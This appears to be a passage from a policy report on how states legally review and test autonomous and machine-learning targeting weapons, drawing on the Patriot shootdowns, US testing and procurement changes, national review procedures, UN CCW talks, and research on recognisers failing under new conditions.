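Lawyers also have to decide what to do when tests are incomplete. Suppose a drone flies 30 trials without attacking the wrong object. A drone that picks the wrong object one time in ten would still have about a 4 per cent chance of doing the same, so 30 trials without an error rule out, with roughly 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 10 per cent. Ruling out rates above 1 per cent at the same confidence takes about 300 trials without an error. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those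 in the trials.

If the drone has been tested in 30 trials over dry farmland, the lawyer could refuse to sign until there are more, or limit the approval to dry farmland and require an operator to confirm each target. The lawyer could also approve the drone for general use on the assumption that later tests will go well, but that approval would depend on evidence that does not exist yet. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the directive as written rules out that last option, because the officials cannot verify tests that nobody has done. For a semi-autonomous weapon, the tests are just as compulsory, but the service itself decides whether they are sufficient.

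### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The United States learned from the Patriot air defence system how much a weapon's trials can miss. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects on radar and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path, using rules that engineers wrote rather than machine learning. It had been in service since the 1980s and had been tested many times when US forces took it to Iraq in 2003.

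On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's electronic check for friendly aircraft got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

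The board found several causes. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

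On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes a false missile track that probably came from interference between Patriot radars placed close together. Commanders ordered the launchers made ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired.

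The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Enemy missile attacks were rare, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, giving the system millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen at that scale. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, a more extreme case of the problem with the recogniser near the town. Live trials could hardly have measured the chance of error at each opportunity, since ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials without an error.

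Some of the failure was foreseeable, however. The board noted that the identification equipment had already worked badly in many training exercises and that nobody had fixed it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, wrote that operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify tracks, but that the army neither corrected the problem adequately nor explained it to the crews. The army accepted Patriot for service but did not make the testers' warnings conditions of use.

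The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Directive 3000.09 now requires understandable displays and operators who know a system's limits. But a supervised Patriot battery that defends a base against missiles would probably still be exempt from senior approval as a defensive weapon.

A learned system would make the inquiry harder. The British board could read Patriot's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile and see that they were too broad. If a neural network had made the same mistake, investigators would have found millions of numerical parameters and no explicit rule to tighten. They could retrain the network on images of Tornados, but would have to retest it to learn what else had changed.

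### Less testing capacity, faster purchases

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's managers would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for testing autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including after software changes. It approves the operational test plans of major programmes and any others the Pentagon places under its oversight. The services themselves generally test smaller programmes, such as cheap drones.

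In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He described much of the work it would lose as redundant or not required by law. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would also cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

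The pressure to buy faster grew over the same period. Liang reports that in January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive action against it. This policy makes the legal review more important, because a company's own restrictions no longer also limit how the military uses its models.

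The June memorandum continued in the same direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. The administration does not present this as a choice between speed and safety. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum, the White House promises that the systems US forces receive will be robust, steerable and controllable.

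Hegseth then issued a directive on 2 October to speed up the purchase of counter-drone weapons, and a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). By 10 November, Hegseth had reissued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

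There is a serious case for this hurry. Soldiers without a working defence against drones can die while the paperwork is under way, and last year's test results may be of little use in judging a defence against this year's drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* concludes that US operations in 2026 exposed the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology. Some legal risks are also lower for a weapon that shoots at uncrewed aircraft over a military base than for one that looks for people in a town. Early use under close supervision could also improve the evidence, because no test range reproduces everything an enemy will try.

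Field experience helps only if someone records it and can tell which decisions were wrong. Many counter-drone weapons that protect bases are already exempt from senior approval, so their remaining safeguards are mostly the legal review and the tests. This makes it important how the Pentagon saves time. Finding funding sooner or running trials in parallel leaves the lawyer with the same evidence, but running fewer trials forces the lawyer to impose tighter limits or guess. Patriot is a worrying precedent because it was also a defensive system aimed at incoming equipment, and its crews had very little time.

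More testing would not solve every problem. Hawley's account suggests that the Patriot testers had found an important weakness and that the army failed to act on it. A larger test office would have helped only if its findings had changed the software or the crews' instructions. Still, faster updates mean more versions to test, and cutting the independent testers makes it more likely that developers will judge their own work.

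### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text that would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for verification, validation and testing. According to Liang, weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop an engagement, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The committee also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

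The repository would address one of the weaknesses that Patriot exposed, and could supply the unit reports that Copeland's governance stage depends on. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal errors before anyone dies. The records of target selection would help investigators establish what the system detected, though not necessarily why a neural network classified it as it did.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. Its Republican majority accepted language that came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text also drew on work by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) discusses his provision on responsibility for the use of force. The test office would have to make sure that weapons work against adaptive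 adversaries, a demanding job for an office facing a two-thirds budget cut.

The House committee's less detailed version left more to the Pentagon, telling it to update Directive 3000.09 and consider many of the same issues. The Senate's bill then stalled. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a motion to move towards debating it failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 votes it needed.

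A later text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and comes with a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its titles on procurement and research include sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, and on an alternative testing route for selected programmes. No section heading in those titles mentions the Senate committee's review process or incident repository. The bill does create a "test and evaluation repository", but the House Armed Services Committee describes the matching section of its own bill as a list of places where the military could test weapons, such as government, university and company facilities.

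The negotiators may still have kept the Senate's provisions. The committee's own bill, in the copy of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), did not put them under procurement or research either, so they could appear in a later part of the compromise. Without them, the Pentagon could still rewrite the review process or waive senior approval without asking Congress.

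## What states disclose about their reviews, and what the UN talks ask of them

Australia's guide and the American directive are public, but neither shows whether a particular drone passed its legal review or how it performed in trials. A state can disclose that it carries out reviews, how it carries them out, what it concluded about a given weapon, and the evidence for that conclusion. Most states that disclose anything disclose nothing beyond the procedure. That may be enough for a rifle, which an outsider can obtain and examine. But the legal conclusion about a machine-learning targeting aid depends on test results, so an outsider who knows only the procedure can't tell whether the conclusion was right.

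### The British procedure

The UK Ministry of Defence described its review procedure in a short 2016 paper, *UK Weapon Reviews*. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a think tank inside the ministry, carry out the reviews. The centre is outside the chains of command of the navy, army and air force, so its lawyers, unlike their American counterparts, do not work for the service that wants the weapon.

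The paper's examples of what needs a review include sighting equipment, target acquisition equipment, data links and "software used for processing target data". On that wording, a machine-learning targeting aid needs a review in Britain even if it never fires anything. When the lawyers decide that an item falls outside Article 36, as a new radio might, they record the decision in a "non-review".

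Reviews take place when the ministry first commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular product, and when the finished product enters service. Between these stages, the lawyers expect to receive trial results, live firing data and computer modelling as soon as these exist, and they list what they relied on in the footnotes of their advice. This is useful when software changes, because readers could tell from the footnotes if a lawyer had considered an older version of a recogniser than the one the army was about to field.

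The procurement team reads the lead reviewer's draft to confirm that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer reviews the advice and also signs it. Both checks have a weakness when the weapon contains learned software. The procurement team knows the system best, but it also wants the purchase to go ahead. The second lawyer has no such interest, but may know no more about neural networks than the first. Either might miss that all the trial images came from one summer on one training area.

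In urgent cases the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later. The 2016 paper also promises a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. If taken literally, that promise would be about as demanding for a recogniser that engineers often retrain as the ICRC's rule for autonomous weapons.

The ministry has since published more about AI. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes AI weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". A November 2024 directive, JSP 936, explains how project teams should apply the policy over a system's life. Both add to what outsiders know about British methods, but neither gives the result of a legal review. Britain therefore discloses that it conducts reviews and how it does so, but not the results or the evidence.

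### Nine procedures compared

The fullest public comparison of states' review procedures is the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sent a questionnaire to the authorities in nine countries and summarised their answers. The compendium therefore describes procedures as governments present them and does not independently verify how well anyone applied them. Some details will have changed since 2017.

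| State | Who reviews | Force of the finding | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Commission with six permanent members, including a doctor | Advisory | People who need to know |
| Germany | Steering group in the defence ministry | Binding unless overruled | Decided case by case |
| Netherlands | Commission chaired by the chief of defence | Binding once the minister approves | Government employees who need to know |
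| New Zealand | Director of defence legal services | Binding | Officials; the public can request official information |
| Norway | Committee under the chief of defence | Advisory | Chief of defence receives annual reports |
| Sweden | Independent delegation chosen by the government | Advisory | The public, for unclassified documents |
| Switzerland | Law of armed conflict section in the defence ministry | Purchase requires confirmation that the weapon is lawful | Not described |
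| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at the doctrine centre | Legal advice | Not described |
| United States | Authorised lawyers in the armed services | Legal opinion | Generally the office that produced it |

None of the nine states describes routinely publishing its reviews. Sweden and New Zealand come closest, because their freedom-of-information laws let the public request documents, although Sweden releases only unclassified ones. A few answers give some information about overall results. The Netherlands reported that very few weapons or types of ammunition had ever passed without conditions or restrictions, which suggests that approval with limits is the normal outcome for ordinary weapons as well as for those that use machine learning.

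Sweden reported two or three reviews a year. If a single target recogniser were updated monthly, Sweden's review delegation would need about five years at that rate to review one year of updates, so someone else would have to check each version.

The membership of the review committees reflects the weapons that states had in mind when they set the committees up. Belgium's commission has permanent seats for a doctor, who can judge wounds, and for an adviser on research and technology. It has none for a software specialist, though it can call in experts. The Swedish delegation includes experts in arms technology, and the German steering group can ask for expertise from outside the armed forces. Whether any of these bodies would think to ask how a training set was put together depends on which experts they invite.

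The Netherlands says it does not usually treat reliability as part of the legal review, because the procurement process already examines it. This division of labour is sensible for a grenade, since a dud is mostly a safety problem (though unexploded grenades can also harm civilians). It is worrying for a machine-learning recogniser, because reliability largely determines whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military objective at all. The subject could still come up in the Dutch review, since the commission can consider reliability data if someone provides it, and it attaches conditions when a weapon raises concerns about targeting. But whether the commission considers a recogniser's reliability shouldn't depend on someone remembering to send the data.

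### How many states review their weapons

Buchan's figure of fewer than 20 countries includes only states known to conduct reviews, so it omits any that review their weapons without disclosing it. The nine countries in the compendium and Australia make ten whose procedures outsiders can describe in some detail. Britain hosted 14 states at a forum on weapons reviews in 2015, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, but a state without a procedure may attend such a meeting to learn how to set one up.

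Buchan's 2026 figure of 20 states is a rounded upper limit, so it is weak evidence of recent change. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that "only a very limited number" of states were known to have a formal mechanism. Since then, either few states have created one or few of those that did have announced it. Even if all 20 were parties to Additional Protocol I, they would be less than an eighth of its membership.

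Membership in the Protocol also doesn't reliably show which states conduct reviews. Ukraine's delegate said at UN talks in September 2026 that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none. The United States is the obvious example of a non-party with effective procedures.

### A review that anyone can read

Full reviews occasionally become public. In January 1997, W. Hays Parks, a lawyer in the office of the US Army's Judge Advocate General, reviewed a new combat shotgun for the American armed services. The army's legal journal, *The Army Lawyer*, printed the review that October.

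The main legal question was whether buckshot causes unnecessary suffering. Germany had claimed that it did in September 1918, when it protested against American shotguns in the trenches and threatened to execute prisoners caught with them. The US government rejected the protest. Parks reviewed this dispute and the later military use of shotguns, including British experience in Malaya, where shotguns hit man-sized targets at short range more often than rifles did. He also considered whether the pellets fell under the ban on bullets that flatten easily in the body, compared their effects with those of other lawful weapons, and concluded that the shotgun was lawful.

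A reader who disagrees with Parks can check nearly all of this. The diplomatic notes are in archives, doctors have published on shotgun wounds, and anyone with a licence can fire the ammunition into ballistic gelatine. The review is also still usable because lead pellets behave the same way now as they did in 1997.

A review of a learned recogniser would have to supply much more of its own evidence. It would need to name the exact software version, the camera and the threshold for a cue. Where Parks compared buckshot with rifle bullets, the reviewer would need a comparison with soldiers who looked at the same pictures without the software. Parks could also draw on eighty years of military use, but a new recogniser has only its trials, so the review would have to report the errors in each setting and say where the training and test images came from. It would also have to state which changes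 would end the approval, so that a reader in 2030 could tell whether it still applied to the system in service.

The shotgun review contained little that could help an enemy, but a table of a target recogniser's errors by terrain, weather and camouflage might be very useful to them.

### Why the evidence stays secret

States have a good reason to keep a targeting aid's error rates secret. If the aid misses 5 per cent of tanks in the open and 60 per cent of tanks under a certain kind of netting, and the army publishes the second figure, its opponent will buy the netting. This reason is stronger for machine-learning aids than for most weapons, because hiding a tank from the aid may cost far less than armouring it against a shell.

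Suppliers also have reasons to keep reviews confidential. The United States told SIPRI that it classifies its records because they contain proprietary data as well as classified information, and the Netherlands restricts access on similar grounds. A company that has spent years collecting and labelling images of vehicles will not want its competitors to learn how. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote that any trend towards openness "will always be bounded by important concerns of national security".

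These arguments are stronger for some figures than for others, however. Publishing the share of tanks that a recogniser misses under netting would mostly help people who want to hide tanks. The share of civilian vehicles that it marks as tanks is less useful to an enemy and much more relevant to civilians. An enemy could still exploit those errors, for instance by parking the right kind of tractor as a decoy, but would need to know which vehicles cause them, and an overall rate doesn't reveal that. A government that withholds both figures for the same reason is probably withholding too much.

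Secrecy also creates practical problems for the armed forces. If two armies buy the same recogniser and one finds that it confuses ambulances with troop carriers at dusk, the other may find out only after it has hit an ambulance. A lawyer reviewing a country's first learned aid may have no earlier review to read, whereas a judge with a hard case can read published judgments in similar cases. A state accused of using an unlawful weapon has little to show in its defence beyond an assurance that its own lawyers approved it.

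### Partial ways round secrecy

A state loses very little by publishing its review procedure. Outsiders can then see whether the procedure covers the right questions, and they could usefully challenge answers such as the Dutch one on reliability. They still cannot tell whether the reviewers followed the procedure for any particular weapon.

A state could also publish the standard that a weapon must meet while keeping its test results secret. The United States did this for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets. A 2008 policy required its forces, after 2018, to use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. The Pentagon abandoned the deadline in late 2017, but because the standard was public, everyone could see the retreat and argue about it. A published maximum false alarm rate for recognisers in populated areas would work in much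 the same way. It would also force a government to say how accurate the software has to be, a question that Copeland left open.

Redacted summaries could disclose more. If a ministry announced that its recogniser wrongly marks up to 3 per cent of civilian vehicles in towns, an outsider who knew that 2,000 such vehicles were on the roads in one town could work out that the system might wrongly mark up to 60 of them. The figure would reveal nothing about how to hide a tank. Conditions of use are harder to release, because a restriction such as "not approved for use in snow" could help an enemy as well as the commander who needs to know it.

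The best check on the evidence itself would come from outside reviewers with security clearance. Sweden comes close to this with a delegation that has a status like that of a government authority but is not part of the government. It reports to the government once a year and can ask for more information if test results look unscientific or hard to interpret. To review a machine-learning aid, the delegation would need members who could judge the quality of a test set, and few people have both that skill and a clearance. The public would also have to trust the delegation's word, but this would take much less trust than relying on the office that wants the weapon.

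Allies already exchange some information. British lawyers keep in contact with reviewers in allied countries, partly through exchange posts, and the United States can pass on parts of a review when it exports a weapon. The Netherlands may rely on another government's legal assessment if that government is willing to back it up or has proved reliable before. Britain always conducts its own review, because states have different obligations and interpret shared ones differently.

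Machine-learning aids give buyers a technical reason to follow the British practice. A recogniser that passed its trials in Arizona may fail in Finland, so the seller's test data, which the buyer can compare with its own terrain, is more useful than the seller's conclusion. Allies that exchange information can learn from each other and spend less on trials. But this will do little to reassure anyone outside the alliance, and allies that all buy from one supplier may miss the same faults.

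### What the UN expert group agreed

For more than ten years, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

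The report covers only some learned targeting aids. Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the report describes a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. According to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, the chair stated for the record shortly before the report was adopted that the group understood "specific group of targets" to include a particular formation that the attackers have picked out, but not a whole class of targets. The American directive draws a similar distinction. These limits exclude systems that only recommend targets to humans, and most fire-control aids.

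Sari thinks the limits of the definition are less clear than this suggests. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, while the final version requires only that they operate together. In a network where any sensor may feed any weapon, software might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to review it under Article 36, and Sari does not know whether states intended that.

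The wording on legal reviews became firmer and was then qualified. Under the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" conduct reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, objected in March that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation. Turkey's statement in the United Nations transcript suggests that the paragraph on reviews used "must" by the evening of 4 September. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, accepted the word only on the understanding that each state reviews weapons "in accordance with its own obligations". The chair had reworded the text the day before to meet concerns about differing national duties.

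So for parties to the Protocol, "must" repeats a duty they already had, and Turkey reads it as adding nothing for other states. The report is not a treaty in any case. Ukraine hoped for a more gradual effect, and its delegate described reviews as "an emerging standard of international law" that the text might help to develop, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of an earlier session that week. But Turkey said explicitly that it was not acknowledging settled customary law by accepting the text, which makes the text weaker evidence for such a standard than "must" suggests.

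The group also had to decide which changes to an existing weapon call for another review. In the December draft, these were changes with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Britain proposed the word "material", which it considered more familiar to reviewers. According to a further United Nations transcript, the chair used "material" throughout the revised draft of 3 September because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous. The revised wording is close to Buchan's test and looser than Britain's 2016 promise to look again after any change in use or capability.

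Delegates argued over testing until the final days. The December draft called for "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in operational environments. The version discussed in September dropped the word "realistic". Australia and Mexico asked for it back, while Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary". Realism matters a good deal for learned software. If the simulator draws its tanks from the same image library that the developers used for training, the recogniser will score well but the reviewer will learn almost nothing. Ukraine offered the most useful wording, saying that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

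The other dispute about evidence was over the quality of the system itself. The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep this requirement. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". Britain explained that engineers use "traceable" for the ability to reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and suggested that the text refer only to explainability. Dropping traceability would be a loss for reviewers, because an army can record which version of a neural network marked a particular truck, and which data went into that version, even if nobody can explain why it marked the truck. The chair kept the disputed terms in his revised draft of 3 September and explained what they required.

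The drafts called for very little sharing. The December text encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions. Britain particularly valued this encouragement because exchange can build confidence in the standards that states apply. Before the report's adoption, Turkey insisted that nothing in it requires anyone to share source code or training data. A state could therefore comply fully by describing its procedure, as Britain did in 2016, without disclosing the result of any review.

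When the chair presented the report a week later, Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting. One of the deleted paragraphs dealt with manufacturing. Under the December draft's provision on that subject, states were to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. This would have given legal reviews more weight, since a finding that a weapon could never be used lawfully would also have counted against building it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

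### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of the 21st, had to decide whether to open negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold supports a treaty and criticises the result, but gives the most detailed account of the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and references to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the references to prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

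The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The presiding Swiss ambassador called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, since Russia and the United States can each veto a protocol in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026.

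This outcome does not change a state's obligations under Article 36. It makes the quality of national reviews more important, because Russia argues against new rules on the grounds that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and a legal review is the main way to apply that law to a weapon before anyone uses it. Russia's argument would be more persuasive if outsiders could see the results of the reviews. Russia is not among the nine countries in SIPRI's compendium, and the United States, which favoured voluntary norms at the conference, classifies its review records.

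## Testing target recognition outside the conditions it was trained for

Governments rarely disclose how their recognisers perform when conditions change, but in 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described how an experimental program had failed a test. His account was first reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article from the news site Defense One. At first, the program had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost straight above. The program, which Simpson called "confidently wrong", was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence scores indicated 90 per cent.

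The test is now five years old and is weak evidence about current systems. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear which change lowered the accuracy. The account also doesn't give the number of images. Simpson's 25 per cent figure refers to a test, though Military Times has since described it as accuracy "in real conditions".

Engineers call a system calibrated if its confidence scores match its accuracy, so that marks with a score of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, scores often stop matching accuracy when the data change. Out of 100 marks at 90 per cent confidence, a commander would expect about 10 to be wrong, but in the Air Force's test about 75 would have been. A rule that let soldiers act only on high-confidence marks would not have helped much,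 because the wrong marks had high scores too.

### How much accuracy a change of place, angle or camera can cost

Newer experiments give clearer evidence because their data are public and the researchers changed fewer things at once. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which maps the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The images came from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public dataset that researchers collected with a drone. Shaya took about 19,600 images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, trained the network on nine-tenths of them and kept the rest for testing. The network correctly identified 96.8 per cent of the vehicles in the test images, but only 22.8 per cent in about 77,800 images from a city, a factory site and a woodland,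 where guessing would give 2.5 per cent.

Shaya then blanked out the vehicles, leaving only the ground around them, and trained the network again. It still got 75.6 per cent right in the training scenes, but only 6.9 per cent in the new ones. Much of the first network's accuracy in the training scenes could therefore have come from the surroundings, which didn't help it identify vehicles elsewhere. With the surroundings blanked out instead, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent, recovering only 8 of the 74 percentage points the first network had lost, so the background explains a small part of the failure. Trees and buildings can also hide a vehicle or mix their echoes with its own, and blanking out the surroundings doesn't undo that.

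Some changes in conditions reduce accuracy far less than others. In the tests that accompany *ATRNet-STAR*, a network called SARATR-X scored 96.4 per cent when training and test conditions matched, 89.2 per cent on a new radar frequency band and 19.5 per cent in new scenes. A lawyer who knows only that conditions will differ from the trials therefore knows very little about how far accuracy will fall.

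More general training does not reliably solve the problem either. SARATR-X was pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, yet in Shaya's tests it relied on the background slightly more than a network pre-trained on photographs. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which presents the model's successor, lists changes of sensor, resolution and time among the conditions under which robustness has yet to be shown.

The same problem arises with ordinary aerial photographs, where no driver is trying to hide. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four detectors to find cars in photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on photographs of Utah at the same resolution. Detectors trained on Utah photographs scored at least 25.7 per cent higher on the Utah test. The New Zealand photographs mostly showed urban vehicles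 on orderly roads, while the Utah photographs showed more off-road vehicles on sand and rock.

Like the Air Force's trial, Shaya also tested changes of angle. The experiment kept the number of training images fixed and varied the depression angle (how steeply the radar points down). Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 per cent accurate at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

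Real image libraries usually have many overhead pictures of some vehicles and none of others. To imitate this, Shaya gave the network test-angle images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types and withheld them for the other ten, then rotated the groups until every type had been in the withheld group.

| | 15° gap | 30° gap | 45° gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when no type had training images at the test angle | 71.0% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
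| Accuracy for the ten types without such images, when the other 30 had them | 68.6% | 28.7% | 9.0% |
| Accuracy for the 30 types that had them | 85.6% | 81.1% | 68.6% |
| Images of the ten types that the network labelled as one of the 30 | 26.4% | 68.7% | 89.5% |

Better data on 30 types made the network worse at recognising the other ten. According to Shaya, the network learned to treat a view from the test angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. A military recogniser could go wrong in the same way. If an army has thousands of overhead pictures of enemy tanks and hardly any of local farm machinery, its recogniser might label a tractor seen from above as a tank. The dataset contains no tanks, so this is an extrapolation, but it gives lawyers a good reason to ask which civilian vehicles are missing from the training data, as well as how reliably the system recognises tanks.

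A new camera can affect how well software recognises targets, even if the scene stays the same. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested software that finds small drones in thermal images, a task that counter-drone weapons must also perform. They measured it mainly by mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for detectors that runs from 0 to 100. The score rises when the software finds more of the real objects, marks fewer false ones and draws its boxes more accurately. A lawyer who receives only this score should ask for the error rates, because a score of 60 does not mean that 60 per cent of the marks are right.

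In one dataset, two thermal cameras filmed the same flights from different positions. A detector trained on the first camera's images scored 62.5 on that camera's test images but only 45.9 on the second camera's. A detector trained on the second camera's images scored 69.0 on that camera's test images. This second detector also scored 61.4 on the first camera's images, almost as high as the first detector. An army that replaced its camera could therefore lose a lot of accuracy or hardly any, and would have to test the new one to find out.

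A score threshold that works for one camera may also fail on another. Lenhard and colleagues trained another detector on a larger dataset and counted only marks with a score of at least 0.25. It missed 54 per cent of drones in that dataset's own test images and 93 per cent in the second camera's images. Yet its mAP on the second camera was 54, so it must have located roughly half the drones at some score, however low. Most of those scores had dropped below the threshold, so an approval that fixes a threshold needs to name the camera as well.

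Even with the same camera, the detector's miss rate varied widely around the average. In its own test images, it missed 12 per cent of drones over water and 68 per cent in urban areas. It missed 38 per cent when a drone was clearly warmer or cooler than its surroundings and 65 per cent when the temperatures were similar.

These are public research models, and secret military systems may do better. The experiments can't establish an error rate for any fielded weapon, but they show that a high score in familiar conditions guarantees little about performance in other conditions.

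### What a lawyer can conclude from a test result

Backstrom and Henderson argue in *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) that complex weapons need reviewers from several disciplines. They say developers should know the legal rules for a weapon's use, and lawyers should understand that use well enough to help write meaningful guidelines that account for technical problems. For a learned recogniser, the lawyer therefore has to be able to read test statistics.

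The American drone in the earlier example needed about 300 trials without an error to support the claim that its error rate was below 1 per cent. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This is because a system with error rate p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n trials without an error, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If the system makes one error, supporting the same claim takes about 475 trials instead of about 300.

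The rule requires independent trials, which is easy to overlook. The larger dataset that Lenhard and colleagues used has about 70,000 test images, but they come from only 60 video sequences, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a detector made no errors on them, the rule would put its error rate below 0.005 per cent if each image counted as a trial, but only below 5 per cent if each sequence did. The lawyer should therefore ask how many separate flights, places and vehicles the images represent.

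A clean record also applies only to the conditions tested. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three flight heights make 60 combinations, and showing an error rate below 1 per cent in each would take 300 error-free trials per combination, or 18,000 in total. At ten minutes a trial, that is 3,000 hours of flying. SIPRI (2015) warned that testing autonomous features for a legal review takes significant money and technical skill, and saw this as a reason for states to cooperate. Engineers can cheaply run recorded images through each new version of the software, but they have to collect the images first. Nobody is likely to test every combination to this standard, so the lawyer needs to know which ones the testers left out and why.

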